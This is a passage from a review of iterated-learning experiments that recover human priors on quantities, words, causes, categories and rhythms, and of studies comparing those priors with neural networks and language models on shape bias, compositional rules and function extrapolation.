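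Tiredness is a poor explanation for these results. Within the same session, each person moved toward a different distribution for each quantity, whereas drifting toward the easiest answers should have brought all the chains to similar places. Individuals also did not settle on constant answers. For movie earnings, 34 of the 35 participants still gave higher predictions for higher figures in their last ten trials. Only 19 did so for running times, but even the sampler's predictions for running times should hardly rise until the elapsed time exceeds the length of an average movie.

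Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that the data from the experiment cannot identify people's prior and response rule separately, because both are inferred from the same answers. People's behavior is equivalent to having the right prior and sampling from the posterior, but the process behind it could be simpler, such as storing many examples and recalling a few different ones each time.

### Words and coins

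Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, used chains to find a bias that was barely detectable in individuals. Thirty students saw six moving objects ten times each and heard one of two invented names each time. The two names were equally common for one object, split 4 to 6 for another, and so on to 0 to 10. The students then chose between the two names ten times for each object.

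On average, the students reproduced the frequencies they had heard. For instance, when the rarer name had come up 3 times in 10, they chose it 3.6 times. Only six students used a single name for each object throughout. Most people seemed to have no preference for regular languages.

The researchers then ran the same task in ten chains of five students. By the fourth student, every object in every chain had only one name.

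To recover the prior, Reali and Griffiths assumed that a learner who hears a name x times out of N expects it to have a share of

(x + a) / (N + 2a)

The prior again works like examples already heard, equivalent to a examples of each name. It favors even splits when a is above 1 and languages that nearly always use one name when a is below 1. If one name accounts for 3 of 10 examples, its expected share is 0.30 for a = 0.026, 0.33 for a = 1 and 0.40 for a = 5. The first two values represent very different priors, but one person's ten choices can hardly distinguish them.

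The value that best fitted the chains was 0.026, which corresponds to a strong expectation of regularity. A model that treated people as samplers predicted each person's answers better than one that treated them as maximizers. The sampler model gave a probability of 0.41 to the exact number of times the next person would choose a name, compared with 0.30 for the maximizer model.

However, people became regular faster than this prior predicts. If we measure variety by multiplying the shares of the two names, the fitted model loses on average two-elevenths of the variety with each learner, so about 45% should have been left after four learners, but none was left in the experiment. Much of this gap could be due to a minority of learners who always use one name per object. Such a learner removes the other name from the chain, and with this prior it is very unlikely to return. If a fifth of learners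 do this, as in the first experiment, 59% of chains will include at least one of them among the first four.

A bias toward regularity could also come from limited memory. Reali and Griffiths mention this possibility because children regularize inconsistent languages more than adults do, and adults regularize more when the language is complicated. The chain does not show whether people expect one name per object or find two names hard to remember.

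Reali and Griffiths showed that chains do not make everything regular. They showed 50 people ten coin flips each, again in ten chains of five, and asked them to predict the next ten. The experimenter secretly switched to coins with two heads or two tails so that the first person in each chain saw a 9 to 1 split. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved toward an even split.

In the remaining chain, the first person saw nine tails and one head and predicted ten tails, and everyone after them also gave extreme predictions. A prior with two parts fitted the data best. It gave 95% probability to an almost exactly fair coin, with a = 525, as if people had already seen 1,050 flips split evenly, and 5% to coins that strongly favor one side.

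This is a sensible prior for coins, and the chains recovered both parts of it. But people asked to predict random events may mix their answers to make them look random, whatever they believe about the coin, and this habit could also have contributed to the result.

### How strong people expect causes to be

Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, used iterated learning to study a prior that was in dispute. Some models assumed that people consider all strengths of a cause equally likely. Others assumed that people expect "sparse and strong" causes, where one cause accounts for nearly all of the effect and the others contribute little.

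In their first experiment, 432 people imagined testing whether proteins turn genes on or off. People in the first group saw how many of 16 DNA fragments had the gene turned on without the protein, and how many of another 16 had it turned on with the protein. They then estimated how many of 100 fragments not exposed to the protein would have the gene on, and how many of 100 fragments with the gene off would have it turn on if exposed. The answers, divided by 100, gave the strength of the background causes, w₀, and of the protein, w₁.

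The computer used these two strengths to generate the data for the next trial in the chain. Without the protein, a fragment was on with probability w₀. With it, the probability was

1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

since a fragment stays off only if both causes fail. If the strengths were 0.3 and 0.7, for example, 30% of the unexposed fragments and 79% of the exposed ones would be on, apart from random variation. Each person completed four chains of 12 trials, which started from different combinations of 0.3 and 0.7.

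Estimates of the protein's strength stopped depending on the starting value by the third trial and averaged about 80 out of 100 at the end. Estimates of the background did not converge. On the last trial, they averaged 40 in chains that started low and 59 in chains that started high. Yeung and Griffiths estimated by simulation that convergence would take about 30 trials per chain, which might have bored people too much. Estimates of the background probably converged more slowly because the data provide more information about it. The background affects all 32 fragments, whereas the protein's effect shows only in exposed fragments that the background has not already turned on.

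The recovered prior matched neither theory. People expected the protein to be strong whether or not the background was strong, and favored causes that always or never work. There is no true distribution of causal strengths to compare this prior with, so Yeung and Griffiths tested whether it could predict new judgments. Another 432 people judged the strength of causes from 810 combinations of data. Bayes' rule with the recovered prior predicted their average judgments with a typical error of 13.5 points out of 100, compared with 16.7 for the uniform prior and 21.6 for the sparse and strong one.

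This check is useful because it did not use a chain. But the new participants used a similar slider and read a similar story, so they could share the first group's habits of answering as well as its beliefs about causes. A researcher who asks about a particular protein may also suggest that it matters.

Another 360 people completed chains with other stories about a machine that detects "super lead" in pencils, the side effects of allergy medicines, music that makes dogs wag their tails, and psychics who make molecules emit light. People expected strong causes in all four stories, but they expected the strongest and most reliable effects from the machine. The prior for psychics had an extra bump in the middle, perhaps because unsure participants left their answers near the center of the scale.

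These differences may not mean that people have a separate prior for each kind of cause, because the priors from the stories about dogs and psychics predicted judgments about genes better than the prior from the gene story did, with errors of 10.6 and 11.4 points. The general expectation of strong causes is therefore more trustworthy than the details of any one prior. Yeung and Griffiths also say that their assumption that everyone shares the same prior is "undoubtedly" false, and defend it only as a reasonable approximation.

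### Memories of sizes, places and colors

In 2010, Xu and Griffiths studied serial reproduction with simpler material than Bartlett's stories. They taught people how the sizes of fish in a group were distributed, then had chains of people reproduce the size of a fish from memory. The chains moved toward the distribution people had learned. Because the experimenters had supplied the prior, this is one of the most direct checks that a chain of memories can recover it.

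The leaf example from the previous section also describes this kind of chain if a noisy memory replaces the sample of leaves. People's expectations determine where the chain ends up, and it gets there faster when their memory is poorer.

Memory can also affect where a chain ends up if it is better for some things than for others. Suppose people simply report where they remember seeing a dot, and they remember positions near a corner more precisely. A dot elsewhere will shift a lot from one person to the next, but it will hardly move once it is near a corner. Dots will therefore collect near corners even if people don't expect them to be there.

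In a 2021 study by Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues, chains of people reproduced the positions of dots in shapes and photographs. The dots gathered around landmarks, and the researchers linked these patterns to how precisely people perceive positions in different parts of an image. The end of such a chain may therefore reflect perception as much as what people expect to see.

It is also uncertain how widely people share these biases. Yeung and Griffiths cite Xu and Griffiths's study as finding that chains within one person and chains across several people gave equivalent results. But in *Homogeneity of Memory Errors*, where people recalled abstract visual patterns, each person's errors resembled one another more than they resembled other people's errors. A chain across people would mix these individual biases.

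*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* used chains to study why unrelated languages divide up colors in similar ways. The cause could be people's cognitive biases, or the way speakers interact and adopt the terms that work best in conversation. Participants in a chain only learn a system of terms and pass it on, so interaction cannot shape it. The systems still moved toward patterns found across the world's languages, which suggests that cognitive biases contribute to these patterns. However, participants have used the color words of their own language all their lives, and a chain cannot separate the effect of that experience from the effect of human vision.

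### Rhythms across cultures

Comparing people with different experience is one way to separate the two. In 2017, Jacoby and McDermott did this with rhythm. Participants heard a repeating pattern of three random time intervals and tapped along. The computer then played back the intervals they had tapped, and they tapped along again, for several rounds. Their tapping drifted toward intervals in simple whole-number ratios, such as 1:1:2.

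The participants were Americans and members of the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. Both groups drifted toward whole-number ratios, though not all the same ones. In 2024, Jacoby, McDermott and colleagues extended the comparison to 39 groups in 15 countries. Every group favored some simple ratios, but the ratios they favored most varied and often matched the rhythms of local music.

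Different groups probably favor different ratios because of their experience with local music. Some ratios may be easier for anyone to tap, but that could not easily explain differences between groups. Experience may change what people expect to hear or what their hands have practiced. In either case, the prior that a chain measures is at least partly learned.

The 2024 comparison also found that students and online participants in different countries resembled one another more than other groups did. Most participants in the chains on functions, quantities, words and causes were students or online volunteers, so those chains may make human priors look more uniform than they are.

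## Category and rule generalization in people and in neural networks

Researchers can't list all the functions a participant might have in mind, but when there are only eight objects to categorize, they can list every possible category and estimate a prior probability for each. Such experiments show that people strongly expect a category to depend on a single feature. Language models also favor simple rules, although they have had trouble with some rules that people handle well. People and networks differ more in which features of an image they rely on.

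### Six ways to sort eight objects

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins taught people to sort eight objects into two groups of four. Each object was large or small, black or white, and a triangle or a square. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight objects, but many differ only in which feature plays which role. "Large", for example, is the same kind of category as "black". That leaves six types, and the table shows one example of each.

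| Object | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large black triangle | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Small black triangle | A | A | A | A | A | B |
| Large black square | A | B | A | A | A | B |
| Small black square | A | B | B | B | B | A |
| Large white triangle | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| Small white triangle | B | B | B | B | B | A |
| Large white square | B | A | A | B | B | A |
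| Small white square | B | A | B | B | A | B |

In type I, a single feature determines the group, and here group A contains the black objects. Type II needs two features, because group A contains the black triangles and the white squares. Color alone doesn't help, since each group contains half of the black objects. Types III, IV and V follow a one-feature rule with exceptions. In the table, group A has the same three black objects in all three types, and only its one white object differs. In type IV, the large black triangle is a prototype, as *Cobweb* (2024) explains, and the other members of group A each share two of its three features. In type VI, changing any one feature moves an object to the other group, so most people end up memorizing all eight objects.

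People learned type I fastest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V at about the same speed, and finally type VI. Nosofsky and colleagues found a similar order in 1994. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* describes their procedure, in which 40 people learned each type. Each person continued until they completed four consecutive eight-trial blocks without an error or reached 400 trials.

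Overall similarity does not explain this order. Two members of the type IV category share 1.5 features on average, while two members of the type II category share 1.0, the same as in type VI. People who sort by resemblance should therefore find type IV easier than type II. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) reports that older people did find type IV easier in a study by Badham and colleagues, so the order depends on who is learning.

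The length of a description doesn't fully explain the order either. The type III category in the table can be described as "the black triangles and the large squares", which is no longer than "the black triangles and the white squares". But the type III category involves all three features, and people find it harder.

### What a few examples imply

Shepard's learners saw members of both groups, but people often have to generalize from members of only one. In 1987, Shepard proposed a law for the simplest case, in which a learner knows one thing that has a property and encounters another. The probability that the learner extends the property to the new thing falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. Shepard derived the law by supposing that the learner expects the property to cover some region of similar things but doesn't know how large the region is. Most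 regions that include the first thing also include its close neighbors, but only large ones include distant things.

Joshua Tenenbaum extended this reasoning to cases where people see several examples and to categories whose members are not all similar. In Tenenbaum's number task, a computer program gives people one or more numbers from 1 to 100 that fit a hidden rule. If the only example is 16, people consider many other numbers possible. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accept 32 and reject most numbers that are not powers of two. If the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accept other numbers close to 20.

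Tenenbaum explained this with the size principle, which says that random examples favor the smallest category that contains them all. If a category h has |h| members and the program picks m different ones at random, the probability of getting those examples in that order is

P(d | h) = (|h| − m)! / |h|!

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, the 50 even numbers and the six powers of two from 2 to 64, and initially thinks "even" is 20 times as probable. The example 16 has a probability of 1/50 under "even" and 1/6 under "powers of two", so the odds in favor of "even" fall from 20 to 2.4. The four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 have a probability of 1/5,527,200 under "even" and 1/360 under "powers of two", so the odds become 768 to 1 in favor of "powers of two". The probability that 10 also fits the rule is 0.71 after the first example and about 0.001 after all four.

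Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, argue that this approach explains human generalization better than similarity calculations do. The approach's predictions depend on what learners assume about the source of the examples. If the learner had chosen the four numbers and the program had only confirmed that they fit, both hypotheses would have predicted the same replies, and "even" would still be 20 times as probable.

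### Chains over the six types

All six types have four members, so the size principle favors none of them. Given random examples, the posterior probability of each category that contains them is its prior probability, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, used this relationship to measure people's prior.

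The 117 participants saw two amoebae from the same species and chose the whole species from the 15 sets of four that included both. Each amoeba's nucleus was round or square, black or white, and large or small. The computer then drew two members of the chosen set as the examples for a later trial, so each person's choices formed chains. Each person completed six chains of ten rounds, one starting from each type of set, mixed with trials that did not depend on earlier answers.

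The researchers estimated the prior from people's choices, assuming that people chose in proportion to posterior probability. The table shows results from this experiment and a second one with three examples per trial.

| Type | Number of categories | Probability of the type, two examples | Probability of each single category, two examples | Probability of the type, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
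| I | 6 | 0.687 | 0.115 | 0.651 |
| II | 6 | 0.136 | 0.023 | 0.195 |
| III | 24 | 0.048 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| IV | 8 | 0.012 | 0.0015 | 0.008 |
| V | 24 | 0.079 | 0.003 | 0.062 |
| VI | 2 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.044 |

Suppose the two examples are a large black triangle and a small black triangle. Under this prior, "black" and "triangle" then have a probability of 0.41 each, "black triangles and white squares" has 0.08, and the other 12 categories have 0.10 in total. If the examples are instead a large black triangle and a small white square, they have no feature in common, so no type I category fits. The three type II categories that fit have a combined probability of 0.68.

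Type VI is the hardest type to learn but, surprisingly, a single type VI category is almost as probable as a single type II category. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this is because difficulty of learning reflects what people can remember as well as what they expect. Their participants could see the examples and all the possible answers at once, and type VI is very symmetrical, since any two members share exactly one feature.

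With three examples, only five categories fit, and the chains converged more slowly, as the theory predicts. Type I was still becoming more common after ten rounds. A chain can't go directly from type VI to type I, because no three members of a type VI category share a feature. Under the recovered prior, the choice after type VI is type VI again with probability 0.72 and type V with probability 0.25. If the choice is type V and the next three examples leave out the exception in that category, the following choice is type I with probability 0.94. In the experiment, too, in chains that started with type VI, type V became more common first and type I took over later.

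The model's predictions for all chains together correlated with people's choices at 0.997 in the first experiment and 0.992 in the second. The researchers had estimated the prior from the same choices, which makes these correlations less impressive. They had also excluded 48 of the 117 people in the first experiment, whom the model classed as answering at random. Because they gave every category of a type the same prior probability, the recovered prior is no evidence of whether people expected color, for example, to matter more than size.

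Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2008) extended the method to chains that pass from one person to another in *Using category structures to test iterated learning*. They also gave some participants examples of non-members, according to *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*. According to *The evolution of category systems within and between learners*, chains across people should settle on simpler categories than chains within one person, because the people in them differ in their expectations and abilities.

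### Categories without ready-made features

Many categories involve features that vary continuously. Canini (2011), in *Nonparametric Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Categorization*, describes 96 iterated learning chains with 1,440 people in total. The chains used four sets of 64 shapes. One set contained circles of different diameters, each with a line from the center to the edge at a different angle. Another contained rectangles, and the other two contained irregular blobs. Each person learned the categories of 32 shapes and then sorted all 64 into two categories. A random half of these answers served as training examples for the next person.

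Most chains with circles ended in a simple division by diameter or angle. Chains with rectangles often separated tall ones from wide ones, or squarish ones from elongated ones. Neither division follows width or height alone, so people evidently used features other than the two the researchers had varied. The categories of blobs were much less regular. Canini measured complexity by the number of clusters a statistical model needed to describe a category. The average was 1.6 for circles, 2.6 for rectangles, and 3.4 and 4.9 for the two sets of blobs.

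Canini concludes that people favor a few simple categories when shapes have obvious dimensions and consider a wider variety when they do not. Psychologists often model a category by a typical member or by all its remembered examples, and Canini argues that neither model alone is flexible enough. But people who can't tell blobs apart will sort them erratically, and erratic answers also take many clusters to describe. The researchers replaced 445 participants who had put more than twice as many shapes in one category as in the other, so the chains could not have revealed a preference for very unequal categories.

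### Shape and texture

Neural networks can also rely on different features than an experimenter expects. A cat in a photograph has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network can learn to recognize it by either. To find out which a network had learned, Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They then measured the share of answers that named the shape, out of all answers that named either the shape or the texture.

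*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) gives this share as 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. People and the network both recognize ordinary photographs well, so their accuracy on those photographs had not revealed the difference.

A network's preference for texture depends heavily on its training. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, chose the shape about 60% of the time. Gavrikov and colleagues also tested vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, which answer questions about images, and most chose the shape between 53% and 74% of the time. Rewording the prompt moved one model's share of shape choices between 49% and 72%. Image generators adapted to recognize objects had already reached human levels of shape preference.

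Other changes in training also make image networks rely more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports this effect in networks trained on images that follow the development of children's eyesight. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports it in networks guided by language during training.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, however. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, a shape share of 80%, as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers the test allows. When older, convolutional image networks could use any ImageNet label, they named the correct shape in 4% of the images and the correct texture in 21%, a shape share of 16%. When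 Kim and colleagues considered only the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%, a shape share of 40%.

People also have trouble with these images. In a study with 88 participants, people agreed much less about the textures than about the shapes (0.29 versus 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the human preference for shape may therefore arise because the textures are hard to identify. Kim and colleagues made clearer images that showed only a shape or only a texture. With any ImageNet label allowed, the same networks recognized 46% of these shapes and 63% of these textures, far more of both than in the original images.

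Vision-language models from 2026 still differ from people on other visual cues. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined two or three objects in one image and asked people and models to name one. The table shows how often people and three of the models chose the object with the cue listed first.

| Cue | People | Gemma 4 12B | InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
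|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pattern over fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Pictured object over written word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| Foreground over background | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| Green over red and blue | 71.2% | 57.8% | 55.3% | 47.1% |
| Left over right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |

The first row is the closest to a comparison of shape and texture, though a coarse pattern is not quite a shape. People clearly favored the coarse pattern, while the models were much more evenly split. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the preference for the pictured object over the written word ranged from 29% to 97% depending on model size, so one model's bias is a poor predictor of the bias of other models, even in the same family.

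Instructions could make the models choose the left or right object, or the picture or the word, almost every time. They had much less effect on the choice between coarse and fine patterns, and worked examples in the prompt rarely helped with any cue. Tests showed that several of the cues for which instructions had little effect were hard to recover from the models' internal image signals. A model may therefore differ from people because it can barely detect a cue, whatever its preference between cues.

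### Learning invented instructions

Sequence networks once differed from people just as sharply in how they combined words. In 2018, Lake and Baroni found that recurrent networks, then a standard tool for machine translation, could learn "run", "run twice" and "jump" but still fail to carry out "jump twice". In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019), Lake, Linzen and Baroni gave people and networks a similar task in an invented language.

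People learned to respond to instructions in made-up words with rows of colored circles. Four words each stood for one color, so "dax" might mean red and "wif" green. Three other words acted on the words around them: "dax fep" meant red three times, "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "kiki" reversed the order of the phrases on either side of it. After two examples of each of these three words, people got 84% of new instructions right on average, and 76% when they had to combine several of the words. The researchers also trained recurrent networks on the same 14 study examples, with 10,000 presentations in all, and no network got more than 2.5% of the new instructions right.

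People's errors suggested what they had expected. About a quarter of all errors were word-by-word translations, with exactly one circle for each word. In 23% of errors on instructions with "kiki", people joined the two parts without reversing their order.

To study these expectations directly, Lake and colleagues gave other people instructions with several reasonable answers. In one task, people were told that "dax" is red and had to decide what "zup" is, with only red and blue available. Of 22 people, 18 answered with a single blue circle and two more gave other answers that differed from red. These answers reflect mutual exclusivity, the assumption that different words have different meanings. Children show it when they take a new word to refer to the object they have no name for. People relied on it less when they had seen counterexamples or had six colors to choose from. When they had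 to combine words without having seen how they combine, 94% of their answers kept the order of the words. When mutual exclusivity conflicted with the expectation of one circle per word, people followed each half of the time.

In the last experiment, 29 people guessed what seven instructions meant without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave answers that fitted all three expectations: one circle per word, different meanings for different words, and circles in the same order as the words. An untrained recurrent network would have answered arbitrarily.

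People had an important advantage in this comparison because they had used language all their lives. The networks started from random weights, so the experiment measured their training bias. Later models also had prior training. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* describes language models that combine ideas unlikely to have appeared together in their training data, such as by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. The review attributes this ability more to scale and training than to architecture, since newer architectures trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data still fail to generalize systematically. With meta-training, covered in a later section, even small networks have combined rules in a more human-like way.

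We can therefore infer little from the old result about what current models can do. Even a model that follows every unambiguous instruction correctly could interpret "zup" differently than people do, so only ambiguous instructions, like those in the second and third experiments, can show whether a model shares people's expectations.

### Logical rules in language models

The order of difficulty for a perceptron, the simplest neural network, is very different from the order for people. A perceptron adds up a score for each feature and puts an object in group A if the total passes a threshold. It can represent types I and IV but not type II, which people find easier than type IV. The totals for a black triangle and a white square add up to the same number as the totals for a black square and a white triangle, so the first pair can't both pass the threshold while the second pair both fail, as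 type II requires.

Larger networks can represent all six types, and they are biased toward simple functions even before training. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that randomly initialized perceptrons are much more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews similar evidence for deep networks. However, part of this bias is toward functions that give nearly every input the same answer. That part can't explain any order among the six types, since each of them divides the objects evenly.

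Much of the work comparing networks with people on the six types uses networks specially trained to share human priors, such as the one in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024). Tests of ordinary language models have mostly used other rules, but *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on similar ones. GPT-4 saw strings of bits, each with a label that could be either the first bit or the majority value of three bits. The majority rule is a type IV category when there are only three bits. GPT-4 generalized by the first-bit rule when both rules fitted the labels and by the majority rule when only that one did. People's choices among amoebae show the same preference for the simpler rule, since a single type I category had about 76 times the prior probability of a single type IV category.

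The preference for simplicity extends to numbers. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) tested whether several language models could infer the meaning of an invented word, such as "bnik", from numbers labeled with it. The models more easily learned concepts with shorter descriptions in a simple language of logic and arithmetic.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison with people. It uses 112 rules from an earlier experiment in which people learned which objects were "wudsy". The objects varied in size, color and shape. People saw them in sets of one to five and were shown the correct labels after each answer. For the language models, the researchers described the objects in words and included the earlier sets and their labels in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on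 the last quarter of the objects.

| | Rules about an object's own features | Rules that also involve other objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 70% |

GPT-4 and Gemma were slightly better than people at rules such as "blue or small" and slightly worse at rules such as "the only blue object in the set". These are older models, and stronger ones may no longer have trouble with the second kind of rule. Models can also differ from people by being more accurate. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that in a card-sorting task with an unstated rule, language models made fewer of the errors that psychologists usually attribute to inattention than people did.

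When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule in addition to labeling objects, the stated rule agreed with 96% of GPT-4's own labels but often differed from the true rule. For rules about an object's own features, GPT-4's final statement was equivalent to the true rule 44% of the time, compared with 82% for a Bayesian model that builds rules from logical operations. GPT-4 did not correctly state any of three rules with an exclusive "or", which has the same logical form as type II. For "a circle or blue, but not both", it answered large green or medium yellow circles, which matched only 71% of the labels it had seen.

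The result shows that two learners with similar accuracy can generalize by different rules. It does not show that people have the exclusive "or" and GPT-4 lacks it, because the people in the original experiment described their rules too vaguely for a comparison and may also have used lists of cases.

Loo and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 7B to imitate people, using their answers, including their mistakes. On new sets of objects, the model's answers explained 85% of the variation in people's answers. Fine-tuning on the correct labels instead made the model more accurate, but its answers explained only 58%. The match with people held up when the researchers left 20 of the rules out of training. But many of those rules recombined parts of rules that remained, so a model trained on "circle or blue, but not both" could be tested on a close variant of it.

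Two further rules depended on an unfamiliar concept, whether an object had the most or the least common color in its set. On these, the model fine-tuned on people's answers behaved almost exactly like the original Gemma. Adding the rule about the least common color to the training data raised the share of variation it explained on the other rule from 0 to only 22%. The model's imitation of people carried over to new combinations of familiar parts but largely not to the unfamiliar concept, though this test was small, with only two rules and one list of objects for each.

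## Function-learning tests given to neural networks

Small networks trained from scratch extrapolate in ways that follow from their internal formulas, and the most common kind continues in a straight line, as people often do. Language models can learn functions from examples in a prompt, and at least one early model had an initial bias toward rising lines. A bias in the method produced much of the evidence that led researchers to conclude that language models favor rougher functions than people do. No published study seems to have given people and current language models the same function-learning examples and compared how they extrapolate.

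### Why many networks continue in a straight line

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed formula, the activation function. The best-known formula is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With a single input x, weight w and offset b, it gives

max(0, wx + b)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero on one side of a breakpoint and a sloping line on the other. A network that adds up many of these units produces straight pieces joined at the breakpoints. The output has no bends after the last breakpoint, so it continues in a straight line indefinitely.

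The last breakpoint could lie far outside the training range, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this usually makes little difference. They trained ReLU networks on various curves, and straight lines fitted the networks' predictions outside the training range almost perfectly (R² was always above 0.99). They also proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks, trained in very small steps, approach a straight line in every direction away from zero.

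Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give the example of a ReLU network trained on y = x² with inputs from −3 to 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at the upper edge, so the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At an input of 6, it outputs about 27 instead of 36.

Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. A sigmoid unit levels off on both sides, and the sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Many language models use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. A single GELU unit is almost flat on one side, but the GELU network trained on x² had 34 units that slope on the right and 30 that slope on the left, so it kept rising in both directions. At an input of 200, it gave about 1,100, while the correct answer is 40,000.

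Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their activation function resembles the function they have to learn. Networks with tanh units could extrapolate a tanh curve, and two-layer networks with squaring units could extrapolate a quadratic. Four-layer networks with squaring units could not extrapolate the quadratic, because more layers produce higher powers of x.

A ReLU network is not guaranteed to extrapolate even a linear function correctly. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network recovers a linear function if it has enough training data in every direction from zero. With one input, that means data on both sides of zero. Training inputs from 30 to 70 don't meet this condition, but a researcher can meet it by first subtracting 50 from every input and output. Without this step, the network may still extrapolate well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

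### Straight lines that people would not draw

A ReLU network's line may also differ from the one a person would choose. Suppose the five earlier examples had outputs of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 72. A network that fits them all exactly by bending at an input of 60 has a slope of 1.2 beyond that point and predicts 108 at an input of 100. A person who treats the 72 as noisy and fits one line to all five points predicts about 102.

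When students in the experiment by DeLosh and colleagues learned the arch-shaped function, their answers at high doses were close to a straight line continued from the edge of the training range. A ReLU network's answers could therefore be very similar to people's on that curve, and more similar than those of ALM, the early network model that could hardly go beyond the outputs it had learned. But the same network would extend both arms of the V in Herzog and Goldwater's task, which only a minority of people did.

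Repeating patterns separate people from ReLU networks more clearly. Rocha and colleagues note that a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but a network that has seen only three will not produce the other 47. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, one group of people continued the sawtooth. People also favor rising lines over falling ones, and nothing in the ReLU formula produces that preference.

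Some networks do not extrapolate in straight lines. Rocha and colleagues describe work by Kang and others on networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended toward a constant, close to the single value that best fits the whole training set, much as a Gaussian process returns to its mean.

All these results concern networks that receive x as a number, whereas a language model receives "100" as text. We can therefore predict little about what a language model will write after "y =" from its activation functions alone.

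### Two biases added to a transformer

By 2023, researchers had trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to interpolate simple functions, but it was unclear whether they could extrapolate as well as people. Segert and Cohen (2023), in *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning*, tried to improve their extrapolation by adding two biases taken from theories of human cognition.

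Each network was trained on 320,000 noisy curves, a mixture of lines, waves and irregular smooth curves drawn from a squared exponential kernel. Given 20 points of a new curve, the network then predicted the next 10, one at a time.

One of the added biases was a relational bottleneck, which gave the network only the differences between outputs, so moving a line up or down did not change the network's input. If the outputs so far are 50, 60 and 70, the network might predict that the next output will be 30 higher than the first, 20 higher than the second and 10 higher than the third. Adding these differences back gives 80 each time. When the estimates disagree, the model takes their median. The other bias was an attention window, which reduced the influence of distant points by an amount that the network learned.

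The table shows the mean squared error of the extrapolations.

| Network | Lines | Waves | Irregular curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.109 | 0.213 | 1.501 |
| With attention window | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.810 |
| With relational bottleneck | 0.073 | 0.163 | 1.109 |
| With both | 0.069 | 0.085 | 1.063 |

The network with both biases had the lowest error overall. The window alone made lines harder than waves, the reverse of what psychologists have found in people. Lines were already easier than waves for the plain transformer, and adding the bottleneck reduced the errors while preserving that order.

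Segert and Cohen compared the networks' answers with the true curves and did not test people. Their experiment therefore shows that the two biases improve accuracy, but not that the improved network continues curves the way people do. This experiment and the results on small ReLU networks are now mostly of historical interest, because current language models can learn functions from a prompt without special training on curves.

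### Examples in a prompt

To test a language model, a researcher writes the examples as text, such as "x = 30, y = 30", and ends the prompt with a new input and "y =". The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and therefore to each possible value of y. Adding examples to the prompt changes these probabilities. Researchers can treat them as a Bayesian learner's predictions, whether or not the model calculates anything like Bayes' rule.

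Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* to study how earlier tasks change a model's in-context prior. They told GPT-3 about five machines, each computing a different function, and showed it five input-output examples from each machine in turn.

GPT-3 strongly favored rising functions with positive values, so the researchers used falling lines for all the machines, with slopes around −2 and intercepts around −100, to test whether the model could overcome this bias. Its predictions improved with each example from a machine, and also from one machine to the next.

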